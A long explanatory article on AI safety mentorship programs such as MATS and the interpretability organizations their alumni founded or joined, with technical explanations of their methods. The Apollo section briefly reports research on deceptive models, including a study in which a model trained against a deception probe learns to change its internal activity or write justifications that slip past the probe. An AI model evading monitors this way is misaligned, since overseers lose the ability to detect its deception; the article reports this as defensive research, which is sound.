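# From AI safety training programs to jobs at new interpretability organizations

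## What the training programs offer and where interpretability researchers worked before 2023

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by examining its internal workings. A neural network learns its task from data and stores what it learns in millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose, so its code reveals almost nothing about why it produced a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the specific computations a trained network performs. Few organizations employed people to do this in 2022. From 2023 on, researchers founded several small ones, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Laboratories, Decode Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Some of their founders and staff had come through mentored research programs in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems.

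MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is the largest of these programs. It pairs each participant (now called a "fellow", in earlier years a "scholar") with an established researcher for about three months. Most fellows then go on to a longer period of funded research, called the extension. MATS began in late 2021 with a pilot of about five people, according to Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and is now co-executive director. He recalled this around January 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. By September 2026 MATS counted 631 participants.

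### The sparse autoencoder paper

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to study one at a time. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of its internal activity. This works as long as only a few features are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity in terms of more readable components, only a few of which are active at a time.

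The model's activity at one point in a text is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), then rebuilds the activity as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training sets M and b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of M is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in c is that feature's strength at that point in the text. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term grows as the rebuilt activity gets less accurate, the second grows as more features are active, and α sets the balance between them.

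The researchers ran this on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. To score a feature, they showed GPT-4 passages where the feature was active and had it write an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, the features scored far better than the model's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. One feature responded mostly to apostrophes, and switching it off mainly made the model less likely to write the "s" that usually follows.

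The method lost information, though. When the researchers replaced the activity of one early layer in Pythia-70M with the method's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that the method also finds readable features in networks with random weights, which would mean that a readable feature is not by itself evidence of something the network learned. Researchers still kept using the method. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites the 2023 paper among its foundations, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describe sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

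MATS was only partly responsible for the paper. Of the five authors listed on MATS's page for it, only Hoagy Cunningham is a MATS fellow. The project grew out of work at Conjecture, an AI company in London, where Lee Sharkey and colleagues had tried the method on artificial data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders rebuilt the experiments and released their own code in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, written in the run-up to the MATS program. Cunningham and Logan Riggs went on to very small language models in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*. Riggs had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, and Robert Huben had one from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The summary post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find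 Highly Interpretable Directions*, reports that the work took three main researchers four months. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, which helps explain how people without an employer could do the work.

### A MATS placement, step by step

MATS used its current admission procedure for the winter 2027 cohort, which starts on January 19. Applicants submitted their background, short written answers and the names of two referees by September 6, 2026, and took a 20-minute reasoning test. In the empirical track, which includes most interpretability work, applicants who advanced took one or two standardized assessments of research judgment and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. They then chose streams, which are groups of fellows under one mentor or a small team of mentors.

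Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often interview people or set a work test, and rank those they would take. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has worked with about 60 fellows, runs a separate process in which applicants spend ten hours on an interpretability problem and present what they found. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS likes this kind of test best because it comes closest to the actual research. MATS, whose staff do not claim expertise in every branch of the field, describes a "chain of trust" in which outside advisors pick the mentors, the mentors pick the fellows, and the fellows often pick the projects.

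Until the summer 2026 cohort, each stream reviewed its own applicants, so mentors had even more say in selection. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant describes having 40 mentors to choose from in 2024, interviewing with twelve and getting five offers, an unusually high number. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, found that, across three cohorts, scores on the central coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The analysis also found that interpretability streams gave particular weight to mathematics and research skill.

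Published admission rates differ mainly because they are calculated from different groups of applicants. MATS gives a range of about 4 to 7 percent. Around January 2026, Kidd put the rate at 4 to 5 percent of everyone who filled in the first form and roughly 7 percent of those who completed the later application to particular mentors. For summer 2026, according to the unsigned analysis, about 2,200 people applied, 600 of them reached the mentors, and 120 received offers, a little over 5 percent of applicants. That cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Since the autumn of 2026, MATS has run three cohorts a year.

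The main phase runs full time in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks, depending on the cohort. For winter 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* list a stipend of $1,600 a week, up from about $1,250 for the two preceding cohorts, plus travel, housing, an office and weekday meals. The application page also lists a computing budget of $24,000, although the August 2026 MATS announcement allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month.

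Fellows spend the first weeks settling on a project with their mentor, hand in a research plan about halfway through and present results at a symposium at the end. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Arthur Conmy, another Google DeepMind mentor, holds a weekly hour-long group meeting, while Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq offer one to two hours of individual meetings, according to their MATS page. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets most fellows weekly and helps when a project stalls.

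Three months is usually too short to finish a paper. MATS's retrospective on its 2024 extension reported that almost all fellows wanted to stay on because their research had only just gained momentum, and that about three quarters of them later published a paper, a blog post or a codebase. In 2024 the extension lasted four months, and fellows had to get their own grants, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. It now runs for 6 to 12 months, and MATS arranges the stipend, housing and computing. In January, MATS (2026) explained that entry depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work from the main phase.

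MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants (72 percent) to its 2024 extension, and about 80 percent of applicants in recent cohorts. The other common figure, about 75 percent, is the share of all fellows who continue into the extension. MATS reported that 75 of 98 fellows continued in the cohort before its ninth. If the 80 and 75 percent rates both hold, nearly every fellow applies.

MATS does not guarantee fellows a job afterward. Kidd thinks employers want a finished piece of research with the applicant's name on it and a reference from someone they trust, and a successful placement supplies both. Even so, about five months after the 2024 extension, 3 of the 18 fellows who answered MATS's follow-up had no paid position. MATS also found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind)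 and succeeded, although many had tried. Eighteen people is a small sample, and the longer, funded extension may have improved the odds since.

### Other programs

MATS recommends some of these programs to people who want to strengthen an application, and some alumni have mentored in them.

- ARENA is a technical boot camp that teaches machine-learning engineering through exercises, without a mentor's research project.
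- SPAR offers mentored research like MATS, but part-time and remotely, so people can fit it around a degree or a job.
- LASR Labs, in London, has small teams write a paper together under a supervisor.
- PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, looks for researchers with training in other disciplines and favors more speculative work on interpretability and agency.
- AI Safety Camp runs part-time and online, with volunteers joining a team around a project that its leader has proposed.

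### The choices in 2022

Frontier labs were the obvious place to want to work because they had large models and money, and Anthropic's interpretability team had published the superposition hypothesis in 2022. But the labs had few openings, and their hiring standards were high. Even in 2024, fellows in the MATS extension worried that top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

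A doctorate gave a newcomer a supervisor and several years of income, but it required a long commitment and a topic that the supervisor would accept. Some people combined it with safety work. Johannes Treutlein was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2022, then started a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. For others, academic work and safety research stayed separate. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics and thought about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) only in their spare time.

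Outside the labs and universities, interpretability researchers had few places to work besides Conjecture, where Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders as a research engineer, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Redwood researchers helped work out how a small language model predicts which of two people in a sentence receives something, and Cunningham and colleagues later used the same task to test their features. When the sparse autoencoder paper came out in 2023, a commenter on the summary post noted that most of the citations in its introduction came from a few safety teams, naming Anthropic, OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood. The commenter was complaining about neglect of the academic literature, but the comment also suggests how small the circle was. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed six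 authors at Apollo Research and one each at Decode Research and Leap Laboratories, none of which had existed in 2022.

The remaining choice was to work independently, on a grant or savings. Independent researchers could pick their own problems and start as soon as the money arrived. They could also produce work that larger groups took up, as with the sparse autoencoder paper. Kidd still considers independent work a fine situation for someone with funding.

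Alumni were less sure about independent research. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs and published some of the 72 respondents' comments. One, who had applied for safety jobs for years, wrote, "Working with short term grants is too stressful for me". Most fellows in the 2024 extension who were considering independent research also doubted its stability, and some mentioned the cost of computing. Fellows who used the shared London office received individual invoices for it.

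The lack of supervision is harder to document because none of the published comments complains of it directly, but it shows in what people valued once they had a mentor. One respondent said the best part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers." Thomas Larsen was a fellow in the summer of 2022. According to Larsen's testimonial for MATS, without the program Larsen would have kept studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, from an interest in math and with no view of which parts of the alignment problem mattered.

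People most openly missed having colleagues. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that the connections from MATS had made a huge difference. MATS chose which comments to print, and alumni chose whether to answer, so we can't infer how common the feeling was. Another respondent had about ten projects in mind to pursue alone, and planned to start with those connected to other people's work, fearing that they would otherwise write up a result, get a few upvotes and see it forgotten.

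## Apollo Research: founded through MATS, then left by its interpretability researchers

Apollo Research is an AI safety organization in London that looks for signs of deception in advanced AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, Beren Millidge and colleagues introduced it at the end of May 2023 in *Announcing Apollo Research*, with a starting team of eight. They worried most about models that appear to share their developers' aims while hiding different ones. Some of the team would build evaluations (evals) of how models behave. Others would work on interpretability, because the founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool any test that looked only at behavior. They admitted that interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models, so the two groups worked separately at first and hoped to combine their methods later.

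### MATS and the founding team

Hobbhahn joined the MATS cohort of winter 2022/23 while he was doing a doctorade in machine learning at the University of Tübingen and working part-time at Epoch, a group that forecasts AI progress. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored him. According to the CV on his website, Hobbhahn worked at Epoch until April 2023 and started at Apollo in May.

In a testimonial for MATS, he later wrote that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who have similar research plans and also enjoy working together. At MATS, many future Apollo staff could see what the others were working on, and how well it was going, before committing to anything.

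The timing fits this account, and one of Apollo's donors, presumably Hubinger, partly supports it. On Apollo's Manifund fundraising page, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, the donor wrote that they had mentored Hobbhahn and were confident he could carry out the plan. The donor had also met Lee Sharkey, another cofounder, and felt similarly about him, but worried that Apollo might be growing too quickly. So MATS probably brought Apollo an early backer as well as colleagues.

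Still, this is a founder's judgment about what would have happened without MATS, on a page that MATS uses to attract applicants, and Hobbhahn does not name the people he met in the program. Some of the trust came from elsewhere, since Sharkey and Dan Braun, Apollo's lead engineer, had both worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture. In the Apollo Research announcement, the founders justified their unusually large starting team by saying that many of them had already worked together, without mentioning MATS. Hobbhahn is probably right that this team would not have formed in May 2023 without the program. It is much less clear that nobody would have started a similar organization, since another group, ARC Evals, was already testing models for dangerous capabilities.

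Apollo's founders estimated that they were $1.4 million short for the first year, and the salaries they paid were below competitive rates. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Open Philanthropy later gave another $2,178,700 for general support and named interpretability among Apollo's main activities. By May 2024, the staff had grown from 7 to 15 in about eight months.

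### The interpretability team

In a 2023 hiring post, Apollo Research named Lucius Bushnaq and Braun as the leaders of the interpretability work, with guidance from Sharkey. They and two later colleagues came from quite different fields:

- Sharkey came from Conjecture.
- Braun studied mathematics and computer science in Australia and developed AI systems for the card game bridge before joining Conjecture, according to Braun's own website.
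- Bushnaq has a doctorate in physics and was part of the founding team.
- Stefan Heimersheim wrote a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge, according to *Stefan Heimersheim*, a profile by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI.
- Bilal Chughtai studied mathematics at Cambridge until 2021 and then became a software engineer at the Met Office, the British weather service, according to an old personal page by Chughtai.

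Jake Mendel and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill were also at Apollo by May 2024. None of the five biographies lists a MATS fellowship, although biographies this short could omit one. Sharkey's supervision of MATS fellows is a better-documented connection. In its one-year update, Apollo Research (2024) listed four projects he had supervised, including the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

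### From sparse autoencoders to parameter decomposition

For the first six months, the team kept its interpretability work private because it feared that publishing might help others build more capable AI. According to the one-year update, the lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than expected, and the leaders were unsure whether keeping the work private had been the right choice.

One early project improved the training of sparse autoencoders. The team's more ambitious project was the Local Interaction Basis, a new way of describing a network's activity, meant to pick out features that matter for the network's output and interact with only a few others. The AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* page lists eleven authors on the resulting post. The results were mostly negative. Apollo's leaders concluded that they had tried to invent a framework and a technique at the same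 time, in about nine months, and moved to large models before they were sure the method worked on small ones.

By the end of 2024, the team had divided its effort. One group tested whether probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could detect deception. Early results suggested that probes could serve as one safeguard among several but were too unreliable to use alone. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn published this work as *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (ICML 2025, according to ML Anthology). Sharkey coordinated the review of open problems in the field, which grew out of a large donor's request for a funding proposal. The rest of the effort went into parameter decomposition.

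Parameter decomposition began as a response to problems with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder takes apart a network's activity, which changes with every input, while parameter decomposition takes apart the learned numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the network computes. Sharkey explained why this matters in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Nathan Labenz. If a researcher finds one pattern of activity for cats in one position and another for cats in a second position, the network may still treat both simply as cats. The researcher has to study what the network does with the patterns to find out.

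Sharkey gave Daniel Filan another reason in episode 41 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety. The features an autoencoder finds for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen tend to point in similar directions. Sharkey suspects this is because the network later performs the same "German" computation on all of them. If so, the features are not the basic units, and the computation they share should be visible in the weights.

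Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim, Mendel and Sharkey published the first version in January 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method strings all the network's weights into one long vector θ and looks for components of the same length that add up to it:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Many sets of vectors add up to θ, so the method adds two more requirements. The network should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, responds to a single direction in the network's activity and produces output along a single direction. Without the simplicity requirement, one component identical to the whole network would satisfy the others.

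Each training step runs the network twice. After the first run, the method estimates how much each component contributed to the output, using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. It then runs the network again with only the k components that had the largest estimated contributions, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original.

The method worked on toy models, tiny networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew because they had designed them. It was impractical for larger networks because every component took up as much memory as the entire network, the results depended heavily on guessing the right k, and gradients are often a poor guide to what a component contributes. The method also assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in its weights, and the paper leaves open whether this holds outside toy models.

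### The split in 2025

In December 2024, Apollo Research still had large plans for interpretability. Its *18-month update* (2024) said that most interpretability research followed the directions that frontier AI companies were pursuing, and that an organization outside those companies should improve the methods and look for flaws in them. Apollo's leaders wanted Apollo to fill that role and were looking for a large funder. They were also still seeking long-term commitments of at least a million dollars a year from philanthropists, and fundraising took up much of their time.

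By early June 2025, Sharkey was at Goodfire, and Filan introduced him as having recently left Apollo. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that "we" had decided it was probably better for Apollo to "double down" on evals. He said this left his team "a bit in the lurch" but that everyone agreed it was the right step. Braun and Bushnaq moved with him.

Sharkey already knew Goodfire well because he had introduced two of its founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, to each other. McGrath had been an official adviser to Apollo. Goodfire announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, and Sharkey agreed when Labenz suggested that private money for computing could make a big difference to the research.

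Apollo does not appear to have published its own reason for the change. In its list of company news, the next item after the December 2024 update is a November 2025 post about research norms. In his account, Sharkey does not explain why evals were the better choice, either. Funding may be part of the reason. The interpretability plan needed a large new funder, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute had already paid Apollo to build evals, and OpenAI had worked with Apollo to test o1 before its release. But this is an inference, and Sharkey did not say that the search for a funder had failed.

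Some of the team went elsewhere, and work on detecting deception continued outside Apollo too. Heimersheim worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind. His publications at FAR.AI include a study of what happens when developers train a model against a deception probe. The model can learn to change its internal activity so that the probe misses the deception, or to write deceptive text with justifications that get past the probe. The researchers could suppress both by combining a strong enough penalty for detected deception with a limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point.

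Chughtai also went to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's page *Bilal Chughtai*. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong lists Chughtai as one of three primary contributors to a paper with the company's interpretability team. That team has also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Its members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measure their progress on practical tasks.

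Goodfire therefore hired these three researchers from another new organization, not from independent research or a frontier lab. At least two of their former colleagues ended up at a frontier lab.

### Apollo becomes a company

On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Until then it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes legal responsibility for another project's money. Apollo said it was making the change because demand for its research and evals was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The announcement does not mention interpretability.

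The new company raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a product team to build software that monitors AI agents, starting with coding agents. It bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Apollo had not yet decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but said the nonprofit's remaining funds would go toward the same mission.

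The founders had discussed this possibility in 2023, when they said they might sell interpretability tools and auditing. They would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money because they worried that commercial incentives could conflict with safety. To protect its mission, the company reserved the third board seat, and the sixth once the board grows to that size, for independent directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors, Daniel Kokotajlo, was not a complete outsider, since he had been one of Apollo's official advisers since at least April 2024.

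Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* describes work on scheming, monitoring and governance, and lists no interpretability team. An AI schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Evals remained central to this work, but they had become the second priority, behind research into whether and how future models will start to scheme. The monitoring team sells Watcher, a product that can block or redirect a coding agent while it is working and lets customers examine what their agents did earlier.

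### Parameter decomposition at Goodfire

The team continued the research almost without a break after its employer lost interest in the subject. This was possible because three of the method's five authors stayed together and Goodfire was willing to fund a technique that still worked only on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a second version of the method and was published under Goodfire's name in June. According to a footnote, Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work while at Apollo.

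The new method saves memory by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

It also replaces the gradient estimates with a direct test of what the network can do without. For each input, small additional networks predict how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the predicted importance of piece c is g_c, the method multiplies that piece by

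m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and complete removal. Training pushes the network's output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and penalizes high importance scores. A piece can therefore keep a high score only if removing it would change the output.

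The second version found the known mechanisms in all the toy models the team had used before, and in two harder ones where the first version had failed. The researchers still had to group the pieces into complete mechanisms themselves, which was easy only because they already knew the answer. Sharkey guessed in the AXRP interview that a version for larger models was between three months and three years away.

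About ten months later, the team applied a third version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that random removal was too lenient a test, because random numbers rarely produce the most damaging combination. The third version uses an optimizer to search for damaging combinations and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

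Many of the resulting pieces were easy to interpret. The pieces were about as interpretable as the features from transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that imitates what a layer computes, and less prone to feature splitting, in which a method breaks one concept into many narrow ones. Some belonged to computations that the model spreads over several attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Methods that study one head at a time can miss such computations. As a first practical test, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

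Of the paper's eight authors, Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun came from Apollo, and Oliver Clive-Griffin also works at Goodfire. Three others were at MATS, and their contributions included the comparison with transcoders and much of the algorithm for grouping pieces. Linda Linsefors worked independently on a grant from Coefficient Giving. The team also thanks Heimersheim, a colleague who had gone elsewhere, for detailed technical discussions. Sharkey and Bushnaq expect their MATS fellows' projects to draw on ideas from parameter decomposition.

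The model in the 2026 paper is tiny by current standards. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey call fully decomposing a large model "a costly and risky endeavor". Their less demanding alternative recovers only the components that handle a chosen set of inputs, such as a single prompt or all code in one language, and leaves the rest of the network as one large, uninterpreted component.

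## Timaeus and Simplex: research groups built around a mathematical theory

Apollo's interpretability researchers tried several methods before settling on parameter decomposition. Timaeus began with an existing theory from statistics and Simplex with one from physics, and each set out to show that its theory explains what happens inside neural networks. Each group has a former MATS fellow among its founders.

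### From MATS to Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and cofounded a health-technology startup before turning to AI safety. He took part in MATS 3.0 and its extension, 3.1, under Evan Hubinger, who works on deceptive AI and also mentored Hobbhahn. Afterward, Hoogland took up singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Daniel Murfet, another mathematician, then at the University of Melbourne, worked out how to apply it to alignment.

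Before announcing Timaeus in late October 2023, Hoogland and his colleagues held a conference on the theory in Berkeley in June and July and a retreat in Amsterdam in September. A hackathon in Melbourne and a conference in Oxford took place that autumn. Hoogland's cofounders were Stan van Wingerden, a physics graduate of the same university who had been chief technology officer of a trading firm, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London with a background in mathematics.

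MATS's clearest contribution was funding. In its founding announcement, Timaeus reported a $142,000 grant through Manifund and named four main donors, including Hubinger and Ryan Kidd of MATS. Hubinger also became an adviser. Timaeus did not credit MATS in the announcement with bringing the founders together, and two of them may well have met in Amsterdam.

### Singular learning theory

A network's loss is its average error on the training data. If each possible setting of the network's weights is a place on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there, then training is a search for low ground. Classical statistics assumes the lowest point is the bottom of a bowl, where any change to the weights makes the predictions worse. In a neural network, many settings of the weights give exactly the same predictions, so the low ground forms flat valleys that can cross one another. Mathematicians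 call such models singular.

The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which is small where there is a lot of room at the bottom of the valley and large where the low ground is cramped. It serves as a measure of how complex a solution is. Watanabe studied an idealized learner that weighs all settings of the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For that learner, each kind of solution gets a score of roughly

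F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's loss. The lowest score wins. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while a more accurate but more complicated one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 1,046 and the complicated one about 1,361, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples the scores are about 10,058 and 9,576, and the preference has reversed. The theory therefore predicts that learning can go through stages, with sudden changes from simpler solutions to more complicated ones.

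To estimate λ in a real network, researchers start from the trained weights, use random noise to explore nearby settings, and measure how much the loss rises. If it barely rises, many of those settings work about as well as the trained weights, and λ is low.

In its review of 2024, Timaeus described an experiment that tests the trade-off between accuracy and complexity quite directly. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. A network could learn a general method that works for any rule, or memorize the particular rules in its training data, which gives better predictions on that data. The networks memorized the rules when there were few and learned the general method when there were many. When the number was intermediate, they learned the general method first and then dropped it for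 memorization. The estimated λ of the memorizing solution rose with the number of rules, as it must if the trade-off explains these results.

The researchers also measured λ for single attention heads, work Hoogland described to Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024). Two heads in a small language model had seemed to do the same job, spotting a repeated pattern and continuing it. When the researchers measured λ on computer code instead of ordinary text, they could tell the two heads apart, and one turned out to specialize in punctuation and syntax. Changes in λ during training also pointed the team toward a mechanism, spread over two layers, that helps the model close nested brackets and quotation marks in the right order. They confirmed the mechanism by switching heads off, a standard technique that does not depend on the theory.

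The theory assumes that networks learn by Bayes' rule, but developers train them by adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Hoogland told Filan that much of the work consists of finding out how far the theory's predictions carry over. The founders thought the strongest objection was that nobody knew how common sudden transitions are in training. Four months later, Timaeus reported stages in the training of a language model with 3 million parameters, some of which did not show up in the loss. But the changes were not always fast, so the team began to call them "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology. This is a weaker claim than the original, but it is still useful if the stages show when a network acquires a particular ability.

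### Timaeus grows, then joins a larger organization

Timaeus started with four people and about $145,000. By February 2024 it had six people: the three founders, two research assistants and a research lead. They earned well below the usual rates in AI safety, and the money would run out in October. In a later Manifund request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for funding to extend its runway from six months to about a year. It did not raise the full amount and went ahead with only one of the proposed projects, a way to tell whether a model passes a test by memorization or generalization. The team worked on this with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

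Larger funders then began supporting Timaeus. By February 2025 it had eight staff, expected to grow to as many as twelve, and had about $2.5 million for the year. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two grants from Open Philanthropy totaling $1,557,000. If all of that was for 2025, Open Philanthropy supplied more than 60 percent of the budget.

By then the team had settled one of its main technical worries, whether it could estimate λ in models with billions of parameters. It hoped to show concrete safety improvements on the most advanced models within 6 to 12 months, which appears to have been too optimistic. In June 2026 Hoogland, van Wingerden, Murfet and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus joined researchers from the AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. The founders concede in its launch post that no nonprofit working on alignment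 theory had yet changed how developers build the most advanced models. They also describe singular learning theory as incomplete for their purposes, since it might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behavior to aim for.

Resolution aims to pursue several theories at once and to automate much of the research with AI. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads it, and research directors under him choose their own topics and staff. Two weeks after the launch, Irving wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders had changed the name because a friend's startup was already called Sequent.

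The founders considered joining a frontier lab instead, which would have given them access to its models. They stayed independent partly because they thought safety research at the labs had narrowed to too few approaches, and partly to be able to speak freely if alignment proved too hard. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the frontier lab Anthropic, also valued this independence in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026).

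The scale is new for this kind of work. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with the founders. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

### How the founders of Simplex met

Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded Simplex in 2024. Riechers is a physicist who wrote his doctorate at the University of California, Davis, in the group of Jim Crutchfield, a leading figure in computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Riechers then spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and was a neuroscientist at Stanford, where he trained rats to do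 simple tasks and recorded their brain activity. He had come across computational mechanics years earlier and talked about it so much that he annoyed his lab mates, but had never found a way to use it.

Both men told the story to Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024). ChatGPT upset Shai's ideas about intelligence, because the network behind it seemed too simple to behave as it did. Riechers was also uneasy about the new AI systems, but thought he had nothing to contribute. Then Gietelink Oldenziel, the Timaeus cofounder, unexpectedly wrote to him saying that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded "like a crazy person" and explained why it would not work. Gietelink Oldenziel had met Shai at a social event and already had much the same conversation with him. By late 2023 the three of them were working on the idea with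 Sarah Marzen, another researcher in the field.

Riechers therefore had his collaborator and his research idea before he entered MATS at the beginning of 2024. MATS and PIBBSS mainly helped him and Shai, both experienced scientists, change fields. Riechers had asked people at Google and elsewhere how he could contribute, and they suggested MATS but wondered whether it was too junior for him. He found it valuable because he was weak in machine learning and the people around him were stronger. PIBBSS made Shai an affiliate for at least six months in 2024, helped both founders set up Simplex and ran a hackathon with them. MATS lists Riechers among its alumni with the description "Founding Simplex", which is accurate but could suggest that MATS played a larger role than the interview indicates.

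### A map of beliefs inside a network

Simplex's central result concerns networks that learn to predict the next item in a sequence. The easiest example to follow is a process the researchers call Mess3, which works like a machine that has three hidden states (1, 2 and 3) and prints one letter at a time. Before each letter, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then prints the letter matching its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or either of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each.

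An observer sees only the letters. The best the observer can do is keep a "belief", meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it by Bayes' rule:

| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then B | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| B, then A | 59% | 36% | 5% |

The three numbers add up to 100 percent, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state, and the center stands for complete ignorance. If we plot the beliefs that follow from very many letter sequences, the points form a fractal, a pattern of triangles within triangles.

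In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on the letters alone, without showing it the triangle or the hidden states. They looked at its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A linear projection of those numbers onto a plane produced the same fractal, with each letter sequence at the point where an ideal observer's belief would be.

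The researchers checked whether the network stores the belief itself or only its forecast of the next letter, which depends on the belief. They used processes in which two different beliefs give the same forecast for the next letter but different forecasts for later ones. In its 2024 funding request, Simplex reported that transformers distinguish such beliefs in their earlier layers and lose the distinction only in the last ones. So the networks represent more than they need to predict the next letter.

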